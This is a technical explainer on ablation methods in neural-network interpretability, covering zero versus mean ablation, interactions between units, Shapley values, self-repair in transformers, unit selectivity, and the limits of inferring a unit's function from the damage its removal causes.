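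A lopsided effect can have causes other than the choice of zero. In one of the Italian networks, zero lies between the two states of unit 815, yet ablating that unit mainly harms sentences with plural subjects, probably because the network defaults to the singular.

Zero does complicate the evidence for that default, though. Lakretz and colleagues inferred it from the fact that accuracy on plural subjects fell far below 50% when they ablated several units. In networks whose top units store only plural, each zero also adds a false singular signal, which would push accuracy down even without a default. (The separate evidence for a singular default in the English network, from the constants in its gates, doesn't depend on ablation.)

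### Overriding the output or the cell

An experimenter can write the replacement value into an LSTM unit's output h or into its cell state C. If the value is zero at every word, the two choices are equivalent, because a cell state of zero gives an output of o·tanh(0) = 0 for any value of the output gate o.

Fixing the cell and fixing the output have different effects at any value other than zero. If the experimenter holds the cell at −1, the unit outputs about −0.08 when the output gate is at 0.1 and about −0.76 when it is at 1. The output gate depends on the words the network has read, so the unit can still pass on information about the sentence. Fixing the output at −0.76 prevents this.

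Zeroing a unit's output and zeroing its cell also have different effects when the intervention lasts for only one word. Zeroing the output once leaves the grammatical number stored in the cell. Zeroing the cell at the second "the" in "the boys near the car" erases the number permanently, because the input gate stays nearly shut until the verb. Overriding the cell once therefore tests whether the unit stores the number, while overriding the output once tests whether other units depend on the value at that word.

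A similar mistake is easy to make in transformers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes code that appears to zero one attention head but actually zeroes values after the network has mixed the outputs of all the heads. This damages every head a little instead of removing one.

### How much the choice changes the results

When an experiment removes a few important components, the replacement value often makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points when zero replaced their activations and by 36.3 points when the mean did, a difference well within the variation between test samples. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same top-ranked group of components in the smallest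 GPT-2 whether it used zero, mean or swapped-in values, although the effect sizes differed.

How closely zero and mean ablation agree depends on how far a unit's activations usually are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most responsive to grammar in seven language models and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation between the drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose mean activations are almost exactly zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found that the replacement mattered in GPT-2. When it ranked attention heads by ablating them one at a time, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation.

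Li and Janson's comparison also used GPT-2, so their figure of 11.1% may make zero look worse than it would in many newer models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) replaced weights rather than activations. Replacing them with zero or with the overall mean gave similar results, which the same reasoning explains, because the mean weight was very close to zero.

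Replacing an activation with its mean is not always gentler than replacing it with zero, though researchers often describe it that way. In tests on reward models, which score other models' answers, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation, and used zero ablation for its remaining experiments.

The replacement value matters far more when an experiment keeps a few components and replaces the rest than when it replaces only a few. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both kinds of test on a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, using the same components and the same three replacement values.

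| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal results lie within seven points of one another, while the keep-only results differ by thirty points, and the survival rate is eleven times as high with zeros as with resampled values. Part of the reason is probably that a removal test inserts artificial values for only a small number of the model's 46,080 components (by Oskin's count), while a keep-only test inserts them for tens of thousands.

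Oskin gives a more specific reason why zero looks so good in the keep-only test. At a given position, most of what the model's components write lowers the score of the word the model will predict. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set removes these negative contributions too, so the predicted word can score higher than it does in the intact model.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of how zeroing can mislead. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set of attention heads retained 69.9% of the intact model's accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed. Yet zeroing that set instead lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that several sets of heads can do the same work.

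Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that keep-only scores for well-known transformer circuits change a lot with details of the ablation method. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination of choices, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

A keep-only finding can still hold when the replacement value changes if the experimenter searches for a new set with each value. Oskin looked for small sets of components that could reproduce a prediction by themselves, first replacing everything else with zeros and then with an estimate of the signal that each layer passes on regardless of the prediction. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the estimated signal.

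## What does removing one unit at a time miss?

A single-unit sweep tests each unit while all the others are working. It can overlook a unit if another unit can perform the same function, and it doesn't show what happens when two units are removed together. The damage measured from removing one unit can also be misleadingly small, because later components respond to the altered inputs. In transformer language models, this response can restore much of what the ablation removed.

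### How the effects of two units combine

Suppose units a and b each have an activation of 1, ablation sets an activation to 0, and the network's score is its output. If the output is max(a, b), the larger of the two activations, the units are redundant, because removing either one leaves the score at 1 and removing both lowers it to 0. If the output is a × b, the units are jointly necessary, because removing either one lowers the score to 0, and it stays at 0 when the other is removed too.

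Removing one unit at a time can also give the wrong idea of whether a unit helps or hurts. Suppose a network's loss is 1.0 when it is intact, 0.9 with either of two units removed, and 1.5 with both removed. This could happen if the two units together push a score slightly too high, either one alone brings it closer to the best value, and with neither it is far too low. Both units look harmful when removed separately, even though the network needs at least one of them.

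The table counts a lower score or a higher loss as damage.

| Case | Effect of a | Effect of b | Sum | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Loss example | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | +0.7 |

The last column is what the single effects leave out:

    interaction(a, b) = effect(a and b removed) − effect(a) − effect(b)

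For larger groups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the standard result that the joint effect is the sum of all the single effects, plus an interaction for every pair, every triple, and so on. A sweep measures only the single effects.

The English LSTM probably contains examples of both redundancy and joint necessity. Its ten short-range number units carry much the same information, so the sweep found none of them. Joint necessity can arise because an LSTM unit's output is its output gate multiplied by a function of its cell state. If one unit holds another's output gate open, the network may need both units to use the value stored in the second.

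Redundancy can be large in trained language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives an example from the smallest GPT-2, using sentences like Li and Janson's, which the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads help copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

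### Why nobody can test every group

The LSTM's 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs. Testing each pair on 600 sentences would take about 507 million sentence runs per condition, 650 times as many as the single-unit sweep. There are about 365 million triples and nearly 4 × 10²⁴ groups of ten. The number of possible groups of any size has 392 digits.

Sajjad and colleagues describe the search for groups of units by ablation as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of units. Researchers therefore use shortcuts that can miss a group, such as removing one unit at a time, extending only the most promising groups, or clustering units with similar activations and ablating each cluster.

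The top-k ablation in the Italian study, for instance, ranks units by their single effects, so it finds a group only when removing each member alone does visible damage. Two units that combine as max(a, b) have no single effect, so they would be near the bottom of the ranking. The two units in the loss example would rank below units that do nothing. Two units that combine as a × b would both be near the top, though removing the second after the first does no further damage.

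Measuring the effects again after each removal can reveal units that single removals miss. Suppose the output is max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9, and a third unit, c, also has an activation of 0.9 but connects to nothing. In the intact network, b and c have the same activation, and removing or slightly changing either one leaves the output unchanged, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. After a is removed, the output is 0.9. Removing b then lowers it to 0, while removing c has no effect.

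*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a search method. Given a group that an experimenter already considers important, it scores every other component by

    growth = size of its effect with the group removed
             − size of its effect with the group present

The number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. When the experimenters removed GPT-2's three name-copying heads as the group, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablations. The figure was only 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that changed the output about as much, so the result depended on which heads they removed and not just on how much the removal changed the output.

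The method was much less accurate outside this well-studied case. In twelve further tests, the correlation between the growth scores and how much components actually compensated averaged only 0.12. The method also requires a group to start from. If two units are equally good substitutes for each other, neither stands out in the sweep, and finding them may require trying each unit as the first removal, which amounts to testing all pairs.

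### Averaging over every order of removal

Shapley values account for interactions between units by averaging. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Here the players are the units and the winnings are the network's performance. A unit's Shapley value is how much performance rises when the unit is added to those already present, averaged over all orders in which the units could be added.

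Two units can join in only two orders. For max(a, b), the first unit to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. For a × b, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each unit's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in both cases. The sweep does distinguish them, because removing a single unit has an effect of 0 for max(a, b) and 1 for a × b.

The reason is that, for two units, the Shapley value equals the single effect plus half the interaction:

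    max(a, b):      0 + 1/2 = 0.5
    a × b:          1 − 1/2 = 0.5
    loss example:   −0.1 + 0.7/2 = 0.25

In the loss example this helps, because the positive values correctly show that both units are useful. But a single number mixes a unit's effect on its own with its effect in combination with other units.

For n units, the formula is

    value of i = (1/n) · Σ [ V(S with i) − V(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

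where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain unit i, V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups that are the same size as S. The formula averages unit i's contribution within each group size and then across sizes.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) chose this formula in *Neuron Shapley* because it is the only one that meets several conditions. A unit that never changes performance gets zero, and two units that are interchangeable in every group get equal values. If the overall score is the sum of two test scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two tests. The values of all units sum to the network's performance. These conditions are meant to divide credit fairly, and none requires the values to show which units can replace each other.

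The exact calculation needs every group, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values in three ways:

1. They drew random orders, removed units from the intact network in each order, and recorded how much performance fell at each step. The average fall for a unit is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.
2. Once performance fell below a threshold, they treated the network as dead and counted the remaining units in that order as contributing nothing. This reduced the computation by almost a factor of ten.
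3. They looked only for the 100 most important units. They kept a confidence range for each unit and went on sampling only those whose range still included the 100th-largest value. In a network with 2,976 filters, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000.

Ghorbani and Zou removed whole filters rather than single units, by fixing each filter's output at its mean. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

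Random filters are an easy comparison to beat in a network where most filters matter little. A more informative test, on four image classes such as zebras, compared Shapley values with single-removal effects. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class made the network stop recognising it sooner than removing those with the largest single effects. This test favours Shapley values, because it removes filters in groups and Shapley values average a filter's effect over groups.

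Shapley values can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou computed them for the filters of a network that classified faces by gender, using accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces as the measure. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test set.

A Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over many damaged versions of the network, most of which would never be used in practice. The average may depend more on the lightly damaged versions, because if performance collapses early in most removal orders, all later removals count as zero.

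### Shapley values in a language model

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, 2025) applied the same idea, which they call multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, to networks of very different sizes. They began with digit classifiers with 200 units in one hidden layer. Some were trained with a penalty on large weights, which pushes a network to use fewer connections. In the networks trained this way, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, accuracy was still about 50% after the top 40 were removed. The training method can therefore change how much a network depends on a few units, even when the task and design stay the same.

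Dixit and colleagues then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight blocks called experts, two of which process any given token. They estimated values for all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Removing one particular expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the seven others in that layer made no significant difference.

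They also removed experts in order of their arithmetic values and tested the model on school mathematics problems, on which the intact model was about 65% accurate. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single top-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

Each expert contains a huge number of units, and even at this coarse scale the analysis took just under nine days on one GPU. It used 1,000 random orders of 256 experts, which involve up to 256,000 evaluations, while a sweep that removes one expert at a time needs 257. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual values can't be used to tell whether two units overlap in function. They suggest measuring interactions between pairs, but didn't do so in this study.

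### When single units have no measurable effect

In large models, the effect of removing one unit may be too small to measure at all. Mishra (2026) studied this in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its feed-forward blocks have 250,880 units, 8,960 in each layer. Mishra ablated different-sized groups of units and measured the change in the model's loss on reasoning text for school mathematics problems.

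Mishra disturbed the model by about as much as a rounding error would, and found that the smallest detectable change was 0.0001. The median effect of removing a single unit was 0.000024, about a quarter of that.

Mishra also ranked the groups twice, using separate halves of the data, to see whether the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

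| Units per group | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for groups of more than 100 units. A ranking of single units in this model would therefore be close to random, and a second sweep on different sentences would put other units at the top.

Finally, Mishra took 50 groups of 100 units and compared the effect of removing each group at once with the sum of the effects of removing its units one at a time. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would predict a lower loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The loss example with two units shows the same disagreement in sign. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

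Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel and that measuring them is ill-posed at this scale, whatever the method. The rankings did not repeat, which supports part of this conclusion, but the disagreement in sign is harder to interpret. Mishra scored individual units with a gradient approximation like Mozer and Smolensky's, and these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation effects. If the sums are made of such estimates, they are a linear prediction of the whole group's effect, and the disagreement may show only that the loss responds nonlinearly when 100 units change at once.

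Random errors would have made some of the 50 sums positive. All of them were negative, which suggests that many units share a small bias. A bias of 0.00002 per unit would be too small to detect in any single measurement, but would add up to 0.002 over 100 units.

The measurement floor also depends partly on numerical precision. Mishra ran the models in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rerunning them at higher precision should lower the floor and would show how much of the disagreement between rankings comes from rounding.

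Mishra limits the result to one model family and to mathematical reasoning. Measuring the average loss over many tokens is just as limiting, because the average can hide a specialised unit, as the mixed corpus sentences hid unit 988 in the LSTM. If removing a unit raises the loss by 0.02 on one token in a thousand, its average effect is 0.00002, well below the floor.

A narrower test shows that single units can matter in larger models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the experimenters gave one feed-forward unit the activation it would have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. This removed 52.7% of the model's total lead for the right answer. In the other three models, doing the same to two units removed 53.9% to 56.6%. Swapping activations reverses a unit's signal,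 so it probably does about twice the damage of removing the unit, but even half of these effects would be easy to measure. Mishra's figure of 100 units is therefore a reason for caution about broad loss measures, and shouldn't be read as a minimum group size for transformers in general.

### Later components that make up for a removed one

The name-copying heads in GPT-2 provide an example of compensation, also called self-repair. Later components respond to altered inputs during the same run, without any change to the weights.

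Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much it contributes directly to a word's score. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer usually lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. They ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost score.

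Part of the compensation came from later attention layers whose contributions grew, which is why McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word but lowered it less after the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon with single attention heads and ordinary text. They define it as

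    self-repair = change in the word's score
                  − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

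Some of this repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a transformer calculates its scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation increases the scaling by 2%:

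    gain on the existing score:   0.02 × 15 = 0.30
    loss of the head, rescaled:   1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51
    change in the score:          −0.21

A 2% change in the scaling hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

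Another cause is a later component that counteracted the removed one. If a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in final feed-forward layers to small sets of such units. The units differed between prompts. For one head, no unit was among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens examined. In the GPT-2 name circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two attention heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict.

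### Do backups switch on, or were they working all along?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation comes from opposition already present in the intact model, rather than from "backup" components that become active only after a failure. It tested this by weakening the signal of the main true-or-false units in steps. A backup component's response should stay level until enough of the signal is gone and then rise, while a component that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those moved against the main units. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

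This is good evidence for those components, but the paper chose them because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and it used only one task. Its claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes beyond this evidence. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that a single explanation was unlikely, and the rescaling effect needs no opposing component. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false experiments, possibly because swapping an activation, unlike removing it, doesn't necessarily make the running total smaller.

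Components often counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

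### What compensation does to estimates of reliance

If reliance means that performance depends on a unit's activation, ablation still measures it correctly when other units compensate for the removed one. A network that performs well without a unit doesn't rely on it in that sense. But good performance after ablation doesn't show that the unit did little in the intact network.

Compensation can also change how units rank. Suppose unit A contributes 0.5 to the right answer and later components restore 70% of that when A is removed, while unit B contributes 0.2 and nothing makes up for its loss. The ablation effects are 0.15 for A and 0.2 for B, so B ranks first. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may happen often, because more important components may be better protected against ablation.

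Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when their measured effects are greatly reduced. Borderline components could still be misclassified.

An experimenter can measure compensation by ablating a component while holding later ones at the values they had in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this in GPT-2. Removing the three main heads lowered the lead of the right name by 0.28, and also holding the eight backup heads at their original outputs lowered it by a further 0.57.

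Nobody appears to have made this comparison for the LSTM's number units, though it would be simple. One could calculate unit 776's exact direct contribution to the lead of "greet" over "greets" from its weights and its output just before the verb. If ablating the unit reduced the lead by less than that, other units would be compensating. If it reduced the lead by more, the ablation would also be disturbing other units, perhaps unit 988.

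## Does an ablation effect show what a unit is for?

An ablation effect shows how much a network's performance depends on a unit, but not what the unit contributes. Naming a unit after a function takes a further inference. Some researchers assume that a network relies on its most selective units, those whose activation differs most between one kind of input and others. Others conclude that a unit performs whatever task suffers when it is ablated. In image classifiers, selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy and a modest guide to its effect on single classes. Inferring function from damage fails even for a computer chip with a fully understood design. The name "number unit" is fairly well supported for units 776 and 988, but mostly by evidence other than the drop in accuracy.

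### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured selectivity and ablation effects for the same units. They used three image classifiers: a small network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In the two larger networks they ablated whole feature maps. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across an image.

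For each unit, they averaged the activation over the images of each class and calculated

    selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on images of sevens and 1 on the other digits has a selectivity of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if only one class activates it.

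Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Depth could explain some of this negative correlation, since later layers are more selective and ablating them does less damage. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if there were none within any layer. When they calculated the correlation layer by layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship.

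We should expect this index to predict damage badly. It is a ratio, so a unit with averages of 0.004 and 0.001 scores the same 0.6 as one with averages of 4 and 1, although zeroing the first unit changes far less. It also leaves out the unit's weights, and Barrett and colleagues name the summed size of a feature map's weights as one of the best predictors of its importance. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low, so a low index doesn't mean that a unit carries little information overall. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information, which can be high for such units, and got similar results.

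The index doesn't transfer directly to LSTM units, because it assumes activations are never negative. If unit 776 averages −0.8 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, the formula gives −1, which is outside the index's range. For the Italian unit 815, with averages of 0.8 and −0.8, the formula divides by zero.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may harm a network and that studying them may mislead researchers. They note that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves in an image, and grammatical number is more like a feature. The evidence from language is mixed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe one study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. In another, researchers ablated a well-known LSTM unit that responds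 to whether a text is positive or negative, and the network detected sentiment about as well as before.

### Damage to single classes

Ablating a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes and still have almost no effect on overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit that responds to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so losing 23 points on one class lowers it by just 0.06 points. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

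In the network's last convolutional layer, ablating any one of more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points on at least one class. That figure needs a control, because with 365 classes and 200 test images for each, even damage unrelated to any particular class will cause a fairly large drop on one of them by chance.

Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions. If each unit's activation is one coordinate of a point, ablating a unit sets one coordinate to zero. To remove a random mixture of units instead, they rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. With two units, a = 5 and b = 0, removing the mixture 0.6a + 0.8b changes a to 3.2 and b to −2.4. Ablating units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random mixtures did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The concentration of damage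 in a few classes is therefore a property of the units and not just a result of looking for the worst class.

Selectivity also partly predicts which class will be hurt most by removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On two networks not used in its training, the classifier was right for 38% of units, which is far better than guessing.

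Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, replied that the relationship is real but weak. They found a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the damage that ablating it does to the worst-hit class, which explains only about 5% of the variation in rank. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The two groups largely agree about the results. Selectivity is a reasonable way to choose which units to ablate and which classes to check, but it can't replace the ablation.

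In the LSTM, the mixed corpus sentences hid unit 988 in the same way.

### Training networks to be less selective

An ablation can't show whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

    loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity of the units)

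A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

For an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary loss gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no different from that with the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with a 2-point drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet networks reached only about 25%.

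A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty did not just move selectivity out of single units. In those last two layers, near the output, the combinations' selectivity barely changed, and the classes remained about as separable as before.

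These image classifiers evidently don't need class-selective units to learn their task. That doesn't contradict the finding about the bed unit, because the penalised networks could learn another solution during training. Similarly, if an LSTM trained with a penalty on number-selective units still learned agreement, unit 776 would be no less important to the network that has it.

### Units that recur in separately trained models

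Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, selected units differently, by looking for counterparts in other models. They ran two language models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. They called two units "Rosetta neurons" if each was the other's closest match. These units were more selective in larger models, on measures such as how few words a unit's output weights favour, while the remaining units stayed unselective.

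They then tested reliance in Pythia-160M, a small language model with 36,864 feed-forward units. They zeroed the 2,672 units (about 7%) that had a counterpart in GPT-2, called Rosetta neurons, and measured perplexity on varied text. For comparison, they ablated five random sets of 2,672 other units, matching the number of Rosetta neurons in each layer. Ablating the Rosetta neurons made the model's predictions sharply worse, out of proportion to their share of the units.

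Matching the layers matters because ablation effects can differ greatly between layers, as they did in Morcos and colleagues' classifiers. Without this matching, the Rosetta neurons might have looked important only because more of them were in layers where any damage greatly harms performance. However, the control doesn't match how strongly units are usually active, and zeroing a unit that is nearly always close to zero has little effect. A comparison set with similar average activations would be stricter.

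The result also doesn't show that selectivity makes a unit important, because the experimenters chose the units for having counterparts in other models. Dravid and colleagues propose that models give the features most useful for prediction their own units and combine less useful features in shared units. On that account, usefulness explains why the units are selective, why they recur across models, and why removing them hurts performance. Separating selectivity from recurrence would require comparing selective and unselective units among those that recur. Since the test removed 2,672 units at once, it also doesn't show how much any single unit matters.

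### From damage to function

Once an ablation has shown that a network relies on a unit, it is tempting to name the unit after the task that suffered. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Ablating the unit impairs task T.
2. The impairment is larger than after ablating other units chosen at random.
3. Other tasks are spared.
4. Therefore the unit performs task T.

Unit 776 easily satisfies the first premise. Ablating it lowers accuracy by up to 44 points, whereas the random choice of 600 sentences would typically change accuracy by about two.

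The second premise rules out the possibility that any damage would have had the same effect. A single-unit sweep tests this most strictly, because it also ablates every other unit in the network. The largest of 1,300 effects will look impressive even if it is the largest only by chance, so the unit should also have an unusually large effect on sentences that were not used to select it. Unit 776 has large effects on several sentence types and on the corpus sentences.

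Support for the third premise depends on which other tasks were tested. Ablating unit 776 doesn't impair agreement with singular subjects, which is a close comparison because the sentences are otherwise the same. But all the tests Lakretz and colleagues ran in the sweep concern subject-verb agreement, so they can't show whether the unit also helps the network choose between "they" and "it" in a later sentence, or does something unrelated to number.

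Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Consider a network that computes its plural signal as

    plural signal = ReLU(p + k − 1)

where p is 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, k is 1 in every sentence, and the network picks the singular verb whenever the signal is 0.

| | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 |
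| k set to zero | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |

Unit k has the same value in every sentence, so it carries no information about number. It keeps the plural signal above a threshold. Ablating it therefore destroys agreement with plural subjects and leaves singular subjects untouched, which is also what one would expect from ablating a "plural unit".

Replacing k with its mean would reveal this case, but not if k varied for an unrelated reason. For example, k might be 1 when a verb is due and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter might average it over all words.

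### Transistors that only one game needs

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They then removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

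Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, in some cases only one game. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, although by the reasoning above, one that only Donkey Kong needs would be a Donkey Kong transistor. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit that any program can use, such as one that adds two binary digits.

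Removing a general-purpose part can easily have such a specific effect. Suppose one transistor handles the carry when a sum exceeds 255, and only Donkey Kong performs such a sum while starting up. Removing the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong, though Pitfall might fail too if it ran for another minute.

(The second premise is weak for the chip, because removing a transistor at random stops any given game at least 44% of the time. The striking result is the loss of one game alone, which is much rarer.)

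Selectivity was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, though none was directly involved in setting that brightness. They suspect the transistors were responding to differences between stages of the game.

The chip shows that the inference is invalid, because it satisfies the premises while the conclusion is false. This holds even if the chip doesn't resemble a neural network. Engineers built it from general-purpose parts, while training may well produce specialised ones, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains.

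The chip also suggests that the inference is safer when the tasks being compared differ in very little. Jonas and Kording point out that the ablations would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Two games differ in a vast number of operations, so a transistor that only one of them needs could be doing almost anything. The LSTM's test sentences come much closer to isolating a single difference. "The boy near the car" and "the boys near the car" differ only in the subject's number, so a unit that matters for one and not the other must have something to do with that difference, even if it only supports the signal as k does.

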